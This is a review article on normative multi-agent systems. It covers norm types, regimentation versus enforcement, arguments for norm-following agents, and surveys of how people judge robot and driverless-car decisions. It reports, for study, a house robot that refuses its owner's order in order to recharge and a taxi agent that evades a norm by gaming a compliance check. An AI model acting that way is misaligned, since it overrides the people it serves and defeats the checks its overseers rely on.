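# Norm-following autonomous agents: the case for them and the growth of normative multi-agent systems research

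## Agents, norms and normative multi-agent systems

Normative multi-agent systems research is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs and robots acting under the rules of a group. Researchers study how these machines can recognise a rule, follow it, break it when there is good reason, enforce it on others and help change it. They borrow heavily from sociology, law, philosophy and economics, and the groups they study often include people. Advocates of the field claim that self-driving cars, assistants and factory robots must follow legal, social and ethical norms wherever there are people, and that the field grew over the fifteen years to 2024. Judging either claim requires knowing what counts as an agent, a norm and a violation, and researchers do not always use these words in the same way.

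### Agents and systems of agents

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. It is hard to keep this definition from covering all software. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser compared about ten earlier definitions and noted that one of the loosest, from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, includes every program if input counts as sensing and output as acting. Their own, stricter definition requires an agent to be part of an environment, act on it over time, have its own agenda, and affect what it will sense later through its actions. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change what it reads next and because it stops after each run. A spell checker that runs only on request also fails, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify. A thermostat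 also qualifies, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as a risk of drawing any line at all.

An agent in this sense need not have intelligence or understanding, and "autonomous" means only that it controls its own actions without someone directing each step.

A multi-agent system consists of several interacting agents, some of which may be people. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as real or digital environments where human and artificial agents pursue their goals. One example is a junction where driverless taxis meet cyclists and delivery vans. Another, from *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018), is the firms in a supply chain.

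Each agent does what suits it, which can make the whole system inefficient. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes the engineering problem as keeping the system efficient while respecting the agents' autonomy, and lists three answers from Verhagen's earlier work. A central controller can direct every agent, but this severely reduces their autonomy. Designers can instead build social laws into each agent, or the agents can coordinate among themselves, which includes learning norms.

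### Norms and their kinds

A norm is a shared standard of what the agents in a group must do, may do or must not do. Boella and colleagues start from a dictionary definition, "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group", and set aside the other common sense of the word, the average. Where most drivers exceed the speed limit, for example, speeding is average behaviour but still violates a norm. They also cite the sociologist Gibbs, who in 1965 identified three elements in the various types of norm: a group's judgement of how people ought to behave, its expectation of how they will behave, and its reactions to what they do.

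Cordova, Taverner and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems*, separate conventions, social norms and laws by where they come from, whether anyone has written them down, and what happens to offenders. Ethical norms, which Dastani and colleagues call moral norms, make a fourth kind:

| Kind | Origin | Codification | Sanction | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
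| Convention | Habits that grow out of people's dealings with one another | None | Informal disapproval at most | Raising a hand to thank a driver who gave way |
| Social norm | Shared values and principles | Partial | Disapproval, loss of reputation, exclusion | Giving up a bus seat to an elderly passenger |
| Law | A legal authority | Full, in legal documents | Fines and other legal penalties | Wearing a seat belt |
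| Ethical norm | The agent's own reasoning, or outside standards it has made its own | None needed | Conscience | Driving well below the limit past children at play |

Conventions and social norms are hard to tell apart, since people may frown on a breach of either. According to Cordova and colleagues, social norms differ in that members of the group feel obliged to follow them and are willing to punish those who ignore them, even when the breach did not harm the punishers. Norms also change from one kind to another. Bowing in Japan began as a gesture of respect at court and became a social norm that most people feel obliged to keep, and many societies have turned their norms against violence into law.

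Dastani and colleagues classify norms by who issues and who enforces them. A traffic law needs a legislature to issue it and an executive to enforce it. A social norm needs a community. In a workplace, for example, a usual amount of work becomes established, and colleagues criticise or shun anyone who does much more or much less. An ethical norm needs neither state institutions nor a community, which makes it hard to monitor in a machine. An observer can check whether a car stopped at a red light, but whether the car acted on an ethical norm depends on what happened inside it. Dastani and colleagues argue that monitoring such personal norms is meaningless without some access to the agent's internal workings.

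### Obligations, permissions and what counts as what

A norm can be an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020) gives the everyday examples of tipping in a restaurant, which is an obligation where the custom exists, and littering in a park, which is prohibited. Breaking either norm can bring a sanction, a term that covers both penalties for breaking norms and rewards for keeping them. Nobody violates a permission, however, by leaving it unused. Permissions often create exceptions, as when an ambulance may pass a red light. Boella and colleagues point out that this makes permissions awkward to program, because an engineer can write an obligation or a prohibition as a constraint on behaviour, but a permission to open a file constrains nothing. This is one of their reasons for preferring deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

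Sanctions often depend on further norms. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, illustrates this with a chain of norms for train travel. Passengers must buy a ticket before boarding, those who board without one must pay a fine, and the guard should remove anyone who refuses to pay.

All of these are regulative norms, which govern conduct that would exist without them. "Do not park here" is another, since people could park there before the rule existed. A constitutive norm instead creates a category, as in "this sign counts as a no-parking zone". The philosopher John Searle gave the general form as "X counts as Y in context C". One of his examples was chess, which does not exist apart from its rules.

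Adding constitutive norms to regulative ones can make a system's rules easier to change. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre give the example of a fenced field. A lawmaker can forbid people to enter fenced fields, or can declare that a fenced field counts as property and forbid trespass on property. Either way, the same acts are violations. If the lawmaker later decides to exempt fields beside a river, the category of property makes this possible with one new rule, that such a field does not count as property, and every existing rule about property stays as it was. However, this approach requires more rules, so the designer has to trade abstraction against complexity.

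Similarly, when a city changes the design of its parking signs, only the counts-as norm has to change. The split also means that a self-driving car can go wrong in two ways. Its rule against parking in no-parking zones may be faulty, or the rule may be correct but the car may park in one anyway because it misread the sign.

### Regimentation and enforcement

If the speed limit is 50 km/h, a speed limiter that holds the car to 50 makes violation impossible by design, which researchers call regimentation. Under enforcement, the driver can still exceed the limit, but a speed camera detects the offence and triggers a fine.

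Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit Jones and Sergot with bringing the distinction into the field, but use the term "regulation" where an agent can still disobey. They doubt that a regimented rule is much of a norm, because a constraint that an agent cannot violate looks more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. They also give a rough test of where each approach can work, based on what is inside the system. A bank's software can guarantee that an account never goes overdrawn, because the account exists inside the system, but it cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance, because the customer and the pen are outside it.

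Regimentation removes the need to catch violators, but it requires that someone be able to program the agent directly or put up a physical barrier. Regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015). A hard constraint also prevents an agent from breaking a norm when it ought to, which *Governing Governance* illustrates with a driver in an emergency.

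Slavkovik and colleagues develop this objection with three driverless cars that speed. The first is a taxi that speeds on an empty, dry road merely to arrive sooner, and it should be fined. The second is a taxi carrying a passenger in a medical emergency, and the authority should waive the fine. The third always speeds because its owner wants to show that he is too rich to care about penalties. A speed limiter would stop all three from speeding. A camera would record the same offence each time, and only an institution that looks into the reasons afterwards can tell the cases apart. Slavkovik and colleagues also warn that designers in digital settings are tempted to replace norms with constraints because they can do so easily. If people lose the ability to violate norms, they may lose some of their basic rights, and society may become less safe.

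Enforcement has its own weakness because it depends on monitoring. Dastani and colleagues note that monitoring becomes fundamental once agents can violate norms, and many monitors observe only part of what happens. A camera on one bridge, for example, cannot record what happens over the next ten kilometres. Even perfect monitoring would not catch norm avoidance, in which an agent arranges matters so that a norm no longer applies to it, defeating the norm's purpose without breaking it. For example, a driverless car might circle the block for an hour to escape a parking charge.

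Engineers now face the choice between the two approaches. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, treats it as a decision about a system's architecture. Automated building-code checks traditionally examine a design once, before construction, but agents that make decisions every day need continuous checks on their behaviour.

### The life cycle of a norm

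Cordova and colleagues compared eight published models of the life cycle of social norms and merged them into five phases: creation, diffusion, internalisation, forgetting and transformation. Most of the eight models omit at least one phase.

The practice of merging in turn where a lane closes may start deliberately, for example with a motoring club's campaign (the literature calls such promoters norm entrepreneurs), or it may grow out of many small encounters between drivers. It spreads as drivers become aware of it, weigh it up, copy one another and honk at those who push in. Once a critical number have adopted it, the rest may follow quickly. When drivers internalise the norm, they stop feeling that it is imposed on them and follow it even when nobody is there to honk. The norm may later disappear because it is no longer useful or because the conditions that sustained it have changed.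 It may instead meet a challenge and survive in altered form, for example with different expectations for buses.

Norm emergence is the rise of a norm from repeated interaction, without anyone imposing it. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, explain that researchers usually consider a norm to have emerged once a percentage of agents, fixed in advance, follow it. They propose the same test for explicit norms that agents choose to adopt. Researchers who set different thresholds can therefore disagree about whether a norm has emerged, even when the agents' behaviour is identical.

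Artificial agents need not go through the whole cycle. Boella and colleagues mention that a designer can write norms for them, or an institution can impose its norms on every agent that joins. An agent that enters a group without such instructions must work out from behaviour, sanctions or texts which norms hold there, a task called norm identification or norm mining. It must also keep doing this, since the norms may change after it arrives.

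### Normative systems, socially aware agents and three machines

Boella and colleagues defined a normative multi-agent system in 2006 as a multi-agent system joined to one or more normative systems. The agents can decide whether to follow the norms, which the system represents explicitly, and the normative systems specify how and to what extent the agents may modify them. An earlier definition by Jones and Carmo already allowed for violations, but Boella and colleagues rejected it, partly because it left out the agents' control over the norms. Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues (2015), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems (Dagstuhl Seminar 15131)*, require only that the system combine a model of norms, such as obligations and permissions, with a model of interacting agents. Researchers who simulate norm emergence require even less, since they work with norms that nobody has written down.

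A definition wide enough for all of them describes a multi-agent system in which explicit or emergent norms guide the agents' behaviour and the agents can generally break those norms. A count of the field's publications will be smaller under the narrower 2006 definition.

A socially aware agent considers the norms and expectations of those around it when it chooses an action. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) lists the abilities this requires, which are to recognise norms, decide whether to follow them, and adapt behaviour accordingly. A car with a fixed top speed of 50 km/h has none of these abilities, even if it never breaks the speed limit in town. Tracking what people do is not enough, because social norms also depend on what people expect. Dastani and colleagues, following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, hold that a social norm exists only if enough people expect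 others to conform and believe that others expect the same of them.

Three machines illustrate the range of norms involved. One is an assistant, a program that carries out a person's requests and sometimes has a robot's body. Another is a factory robot that works beside people.

| Machine | Legal norm | Social norm | Ethical norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Keep to the speed limit | Let cars merge in turn where a lane closes | Do not endanger a pedestrian to save the passenger time |
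| Assistant | Do not pass on personal data unlawfully | Do not read a private message aloud in front of guests | Do not deceive the person it serves |
| Factory robot | Stop when safety rules require it | Keep to the crew's usual working pace | Do not rush a tired worker into danger |

Sometimes an agent cannot or should not follow its norms. Slavkovik and colleagues describe two robots that break the norm of obeying the human they serve. A house robot with a low battery is told to fetch its owner another beer. The owner has already had two and may be too drunk to notice, so the robot goes to recharge instead. A robot guide dog is told to go forward at a green light, but it detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. Slavkovik and colleagues class the house robot's act as direct disobedience, which an institution should sanction, and the guide dog's as a justified exception.

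## The argument that autonomous agents must follow norms

An engineer could give an autonomous agent a goal and some safety limits and leave it at that. The argument that it needs norms as well has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Autonomous agents now act among people.
2. People plan on the expectation that others will keep certain norms.
3. An agent that pursues only its goal ignores any norm that nobody gave it.
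4. Therefore, an autonomous agent must be able to represent norms and weigh them when it chooses an action.

Alcaraz (2026), in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, lists driverless cars, software that shortlists job applicants, electricity grids, warehouse robots and conversational programs as examples of agents that already act among people. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, is more sceptical and thinks that today's agents can book a restaurant table or summarise a document but fail in the unpredictable physical world. But even booking a table involves norms. An assistant that reserved tables at three restaurants and cancelled two at the last minute would serve its user well but treat the restaurants badly.

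People count on one another to follow norms. A driver with a green light, for example, expects the cross traffic to stop. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, argue that norms make behaviour predictable by constraining it, and that people find robots odd or even uncanny when the robots cannot follow them. Driving software also relies on norms. According to Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, many programs that predict the movements of other road users assume that those users obey the law. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that, across whole societies, "norm-blind agents" could weaken the mutual expectations that sustain social order, though this is only a forecast. People may also expect different things of machines than of one another, but only surveys can establish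 whether they do.

Alcaraz illustrates the third premise with Pinocchio, the puppet who does anything that brings a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket to advise him on right and wrong. Pinocchio is compared to a reinforcement learning program, which tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns which actions bring the highest total. If a taxi's reward depends only on how soon it arrives, the program learns to take red lights into account only as far as they affect the arrival time.

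This premise is less secure for agents built on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of human text to predict the next word. They learn many norms from this text without being given a list. *Reading the Room* (2026) distinguishes these learned norms from the ability to work out what a particular group expects. It concludes that language models are good at matching patterns of behaviour but do not yet have that ability.

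Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. It also needs the value judgement that upsetting people's expectations is bad enough to be worth preventing, which few people would reject. But if an agent ignores norms that nobody gave it, the obvious remedy is to give it those norms, and an engineer can often do this without making the agent able to weigh them. The argument therefore also depends on the more contentious claim that engineers cannot foresee all the norms and situations the agent will meet.

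### Three versions of the argument

Alcaraz writes that artificial agents "need to follow our norms" because they now operate in our world. Ignoring norms leads to misunderstanding, distrust or danger, which causes inefficiency at best and physical or moral harm at worst.

He also insists that norms are obligations, not preferences to weigh against other goals. An engineer could subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for every violation, but if the penalty for running a red light is 100, an agent that gains 101 by arriving early will still run it. If rewards have no upper limit, no fixed penalty can rule out such violations. Alcaraz's design therefore estimates the reward and the violations from each action separately, and gives priority to avoiding violations. The agent does not evaluate whether a norm is good. In his view, this separates normative systems from machine ethics, where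 an agent may balance moral values against its task.

In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) argue that agents, whether human or software, often have to work together, and that software agents joining people need to handle norms because norms keep human societies running efficiently. Designers traditionally wrote norms in symbolic logic, which Savarimuthu and colleagues call brittle. Agents also often knew their norms from the start, which the researchers consider unrealistic in open systems where norms change. They propose an agent that discovers norms, reasons about which apply and what the penalties are, and then chooses an action that conforms, with a language model helping at each stage.

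Savarimuthu and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined childcare robot called Rosie. A child under three asks Rosie for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie has some general norms but can't tell what they imply here, so it queries a language model trained on childcare about whether fetching the scissors would break any. The model identifies two violations. Rosie then requests an alternative that would still satisfy the child, and it seeks the mother's consent to use safety scissors. It stores the new, more specific norms for next time. Savarimuthu and colleagues offer this as a vision rather than an experiment, and they warn that language models can invent facts and fall well short of human reasoning.

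In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) is mainly concerned with responsibility. As machines act with less direct human control, the chain of responsibility through users, owners and manufacturers gets longer. She concludes that AI systems in every area of application must take account of social values in their reasoning, weigh the priorities of different stakeholders and cultures, and explain how they reason. Alcaraz asks for less, since his agent need not judge the norms it follows.

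However, Dignum also describes arrangements in which the machine does very little moral reasoning. A person can make the decision, or the surroundings can make deviation impossible, as on a "smart highway" where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. She calls this second arrangement "regulation", but the field usually calls it regimentation. The machine can also choose at random between two wrongs. Of her four options, only the artificial moral agent evaluates the moral consequences of its own actions. Her general conclusion fits these options only if some of the "AI reasoning" takes place during design, and she does say that under regulation moral reasoning can happen offline.

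The three versions differ in how an agent responds to a bad norm. Alcaraz's agent obeys it unless there is a recognised exception, and the agent that Savarimuthu and colleagues propose looks for an action that conforms to it. Dignum's moral agent would weigh the norm against other values and might reject it.

### Two vehicles at a narrow bridge

None of this explains why an agent that cares only about its own journey should want norms at all. Suppose two driverless vehicles reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends at the same moment and cannot communicate. Each can go or wait. The costs could stand for lost time and damage:

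| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 1,000 each | A: 0, B: 4 |
| **A waits** | A: 4, B: 0 | 10 each |

If the vehicles are identical and no norm distinguishes them, a natural solution is an equilibrium in which both behave the same way. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither vehicle can do better by changing only its own. Both always going is not an equilibrium, because either vehicle would rather wait and lose 4 than collide. Both always waiting is not one either, because either vehicle would rather go and lose nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each vehicle therefore goes with some probability *p*.

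Going costs a vehicle 1,000*p* on average, since it collides whenever the other goes too. Waiting costs 4*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 6*p*. Each vehicle is willing to leave its choice to chance only if these costs are equal:

1,000*p* = 10 − 6*p*, so *p* = 10/1,006, or just under 1%.

The expected cost is then about 9.9 for each vehicle. Both wait in about 98% of meetings, and they collide in roughly one meeting in 10,000.

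If a norm lets northbound vehicles go first, the northbound vehicle has a cost of 0 and the southbound one a cost of 4, so the average falls to 2. Nobody has to enforce the norm, because breaking it would leave either vehicle worse off. A southbound vehicle that expects the other to go would raise its cost from 4 to 1,000 by going too, and a northbound vehicle that expects the other to wait would raise its cost from 0 to 10 by waiting too. Even a vehicle that always travels south is better off with a cost of 4 every time than with 9.9 without a norm. However, these benefits depend on shared expectations. A southbound vehicle that doesn't know the norm may go, and the northbound vehicle, following the norm, will drive into it.

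Norms have also helped real robots. Tomic and colleagues cite work by Shoham and Tennenholtz, who used norms to regulate small mobile robots in traffic, which removed the need for constant negotiation or central control.

The bridge is a coordination problem, but many norms require an agent to act against its own interest. Suppose a taxi stops on the approach to the bridge to let a passenger out. The taxi gains 3, but each of the ten vehicles behind it loses 2. A norm against stopping would prevent a net loss of 17, but the taxi does better by breaking it, whatever the others do. It will follow the norm only if it expects a penalty above 3, takes the other vehicles' losses into account, or treats the norm as binding regardless of its own interest.

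The example also does not cover moral duties. A norm that the more expensive vehicle goes first would cut the average cost to 2 just as well, and anyone who objects to it must appeal to fairness, which the table does not include.

### Four objections

A car that pursues its goal under fixed safety constraints, such as never hitting anything, can still get stuck. Sifakis separates goals that an agent must maintain constantly, such as avoiding collisions, from goals that it completes, such as reaching a destination, and points out that meeting the first kind does not ensure progress. At the bridge, two vehicles that refused to risk a collision would both wait and incur a penalty of 10 each, slightly more than in the equilibrium without a norm. Manas and colleagues describe a car that never edges forward at a four-way stop and might sit there forever, because human drivers expect some assertiveness.

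People can also take advantage of a machine that always gives way. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012) mentions that children amused themselves by stepping in front of a driverless bus during trials in La Rochelle in November 2011. And many norms have little to do with safety, such as the norm that an assistant should not read a private message aloud in front of guests.

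A defender of fixed constraints could add right of way, privacy and courtesy to the list, but these are norms, so the dispute becomes whether anyone can write the list in advance. Manas and colleagues call it daunting to encode the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction and keep it up to date, and traffic laws, unlike many social norms, are already written down.

Norms conflict, and some are unjust. Conflict is the easier problem, because designers can rank the rules. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes driving software with six ranked rules. In one scenario, the car can either change lanes or stop behind an obstacle. The car stops because staying in its lane ranks above maintaining a minimum speed. Such a ranking works if the designers anticipated the kind of conflict that arises.

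Unjust norms are harder to deal with. A norm that made some passengers sit at the back of a bus could be stable and widely expected, and an agent that learned norms by watching people would learn it too. Dignum warns that what is socially accepted is not always morally acceptable, and compares asking the public for its values to an emperor interpreting the crowd's wishes at the circus. In Alcaraz's design, a human operator can switch off some norms, which leaves the moral judgement with a person.

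Advocates can reply that an agent needs to know about an unjust norm even to refuse it safely, because people around the agent will act on the norm. This seems right, but it only shows that the agent should represent the norm. People's expectations give an agent reason to take norms into account, but advocates claim too much when they say it must follow them.

There is no agreement on whose norms an autonomous agent should follow. Turning right on red is legal in most US states but illegal in some countries. Even in one city, a taxi company, its passengers and the police may want a self-driving taxi to behave differently. Dignum cites research by Schwartz showing that basic values are much the same across cultures but that cultures rank them differently. If a car must choose between protecting its passenger and protecting a pedestrian, one designed to prioritize pleasure is more likely to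 protect the passenger, while one designed to prioritize benevolence may protect the pedestrian.

Alcaraz proposes that software models of the stakeholders exchange arguments about a norm. In his example, the norm is not to stop on the road. The taxi company's model argues for an exception that lets taxis stop to pick up customers, but not when they are out of service. The police model removes the exception if there is a parking spot nearby or the road is high-speed. If the arguments end in stalemate, a fixed order of priority among the stakeholders can decide, but whoever draws up that order still has to decide whose norms count.

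A better reply is that leaving norms out does not make a machine neutral. Dignum observes that even a search engine incorporates its engineers' values. A car with no explicit norm about giving way will still give way or push through, depending on what its manufacturer happened to reward. The argument does not solve the political problem of which norms to choose, but every manufacturer that puts a machine among people makes some choice.

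Sometimes a norm should be broken. Morignot and Nashashibi describe a driverless car stuck behind a stopped vehicle, with a solid line on one side and a pavement on the other. The vehicle is a truck unloading furniture in one version and a broken-down car that might block the lane for hours in the other. A human driver would wait a while, check the opposite lane, cross the line and pull back in, and nobody would blame him. The researchers wrote a rule that lets a driverless car do the same if the vehicle ahead has stopped, the other lane is clear and the car's "driver emotion" is "nervous" rather than "relaxed", meaning that it has waited long enough. They left it to psychologists to decide how long that should be.

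In Britain this would often be legal. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) explains that UK rules allow a driver to cross double white lines to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe. A car that never crosses the line is following an incomplete version of the law, and it needs a better rule rather than permission to break one. Where the law makes no such exception, as Morignot and Nashashibi took to be the case in France, the car must choose between breaking the norm and staying where it is.

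This is an objection to regimentation more than to norms. To depart from a norm responsibly, an agent must recognise the norm, keep the departure small and be able to account for it afterwards. Throughout the research they survey, Manas and colleagues find a similar view that an unavoidable violation should be minimal and justified, and should ideally leave an explanation others can audit.

Researchers still disagree about how the agent should decide. Sifakis treats a violation as "a classic trade-off" between possible gains and sanctions. His agent could therefore handle an emergency that nobody foresaw, but it could also decide that a fine is worth paying. Alcaraz's agent is much less likely to break a norm and accept the fine, but it may wait behind the van indefinitely if nobody supplied the exception. Neither risk seems acceptable in a car, which is one reason to write down as many exceptions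 as possible before it drives.

### Reasoning about norms or merely complying

Advocates often fail to distinguish the weak conclusion that an agent's behaviour must comply with norms from the strong conclusion that the agent must itself reason about them.

The bridge example supports only the weak conclusion. A vehicle with a built-in instruction to give way when heading south gets the full benefit of the norm without representing it as a norm. Even weak compliance is hard to achieve, and members of the public quoted in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) complain of driverless cars running red lights and stop signs. But the remedy may be better engineering. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process for turning abstract norms into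 concrete requirements that engineers can implement and verify. People can then do much of the reasoning before the agent starts work. A separate program can also check each planned movement against formal rules and reject any plan that breaks them.

The best reason to want agents that do more than comply with built-in rules is that norms change and differ between groups, so an agent may meet ones that its designers never considered. In *NormGym* (2026), agents had to complete tasks while working out unfamiliar norms. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at both in 44.0% of cases, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. This suggests that finding the norm was a bigger problem for it than acting on it. An agent may therefore need little ability to discover norms when people can state them in advance, but it must be able to identify them when people cannot.

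Dignum's demand for explanations is weaker support for the strong conclusion. A car that applies a fixed ranking can record that it crossed a line to avoid a collision, and this may be all an investigator needs.

Sifakis sets a much higher standard. He objects that researchers judge whether AI is ethical or responsible by its behaviour, when an agent should also act intentionally, understand the norms that govern it, answer for its actions and bear the consequences. He says no current AI system does so. The premise about expectations does not support this demand, since a pedestrian needs the car only to stop, not to understand why. Sifakis could answer that tests of behaviour cover a limited range of situations, and that people trust human drivers in new ones partly because they assume drivers understand the rules. Whether a machine can be as reliable without understanding the rules is an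 empirical question.

The case for agents that reason about norms therefore depends on the setting. On a smart highway, or in a factory where a robot does one job under stable rules, it may be enough to build compliance into the design. A household assistant or a car that crosses borders will need to work out which norms apply and what to do when they conflict.

Neither reasoning nor compliance guarantees good conduct, however. Alcaraz came across norm avoidance while developing an agent meant to follow norms. In his example, a driverless taxi may stop on the road only while in service. The taxi could declare itself in service whenever it was going to stop, and a compliance check would find no violation.

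## What people expect of robots and cars

People may expect less of machines than of one another, or expect different things. Psychologists usually test this by describing a situation to volunteers, changing only whether a person or a machine acts in it, and comparing the answers. Many of these situations are dilemmas in which someone dies whatever happens. Such dilemmas make comparison easy, but they are very unlike the everyday work of most robots.

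### A human and a robot in the same dilemma

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues published an early comparison of how people judge humans and robots, based on two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In their scenario, four miners are trapped on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. Diverting it to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. Some participants read that a repairman had to decide, and others that a repair robot did. As *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) recounts, participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person to save four, and they judged the robot more severely than the human for doing nothing.

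In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) put the same scenario to 1,002 US adults in August 2025. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it. In the last version, they instead judged whether engineers may, and should, program the robot to divert it.

| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
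|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with a mention that company engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants found the act equally permissible for the repairman and the robot. More said that the robot should do it, but the gap of 5.6 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.143). If people drew no distinction, about one experiment in seven would produce a gap at least that large. However, the p-value implies a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, so the experiment does not rule out a modest difference in the direction that Malle and colleagues reported.

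Mentioning the engineers made more difference than replacing the man with a robot. Compared with the robot alone, the share who said "should" was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot and 13.4 points lower for the engineers. Chen and Xie had expected a drop like this, because programmers decide in advance and have time to reflect. The drop is less certain when the repairman is the baseline (p = 0.233 for the programmed robot and 0.058 for the engineers). Still, every real robot has programmers, and people will hear about them after an accident, so surveys that leave them out may overstate how much people would accept.

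Other dilemmas cast doubt on the claim, sometimes drawn from Malle's result, that people want robots to maximise the number of lives saved. According to Chen and Xie, people tend to expect the same of humans and robots when the death is a side effect, as on the mine train. When the victim is instead the means of saving the others, more people think that a robot should sacrifice the victim than that a human should. But Kneer and Viehoff found in 2025 that when someone has to share out scarce resources, people more often want an AI than a human to put fairness above total benefit.

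*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants on rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern.

People distinguish more between humans and machines when they assign blame and responsibility than when they judge right and wrong. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, participants in the United States, Japan and Germany judged an act by either a human or a robot pilot. They found the act about equally wrong but held the robot less responsible than the human. The gap in responsibility was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany (0.8 is conventionally considered large). Participants still rated the robot's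 responsibility above the midpoint of the scale on average.

Blame depends on the choice as well as on who makes it, so this need not conflict with Malle's finding that people blamed the robot more for failing to act. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment on a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. There is also some evidence that the gap between humans and machines narrows when people see the machine as more capable of planning and acting for itself.

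### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys with 1,928 US residents in all. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Support depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In a different survey of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

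Participants were much less keen to own such a car. In a survey, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy the car. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both for the greater good and 50 for one that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want other people's cars to minimise deaths but want to ride in one that puts its passengers first.

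Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring all cars to minimise deaths. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for a car without such regulation and 21 for a car with it. If buyers behaved this way, the law might cause more deaths by delaying a safer technology than it prevented in rare dilemmas.

One of the six surveys also compared the car with a human driver. Its 376 participants rated self-sacrifice as about equally moral for either, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law enforce self-sacrifice for the car than for the human driver, although average agreement was below the midpoint in both cases. This suggests that people may hold both to the same moral standard and still want different rules for them.

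### Differences between countries

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from over 2.3 million people through a website. Visitors saw a driverless car about to crash and chose which of two groups it should spare. The site varied nine features, including the number of people, their age and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones (roughly 75% versus 25% of the time).

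Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin America along with France, had a stronger preference for the young and also favoured women and physically fit people more than the others.

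*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores from the project's website for four countries:

| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher social status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The website sets the country with the weakest preference at 0 and the country with the strongest at 1. Japan's 0.00 therefore means that, among the 117 countries ranked, its visitors cared least about how many people died. It does not show that they were indifferent.

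Research on human agents also finds that countries differ in degree more than in kind. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* compared responses in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem, a dilemma much like the one on the mine train. People everywhere ranked the three versions in the same order of acceptability, but those in Eastern countries found sacrifice less acceptable overall.

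Some of the differences between countries correlate with their institutions. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker rule of law were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and Awad and colleagues suggest that they were used to seeing people break rules without punishment. Visitors from more unequal countries distinguished more between people of high and low status. These correlations make it less likely that the answers were just noise from people playing a game. But the visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. The website also asked only what the self-driving car should do, so the results cannot show whether people hold such cars to a different standard than human drivers.

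### Everyday norms

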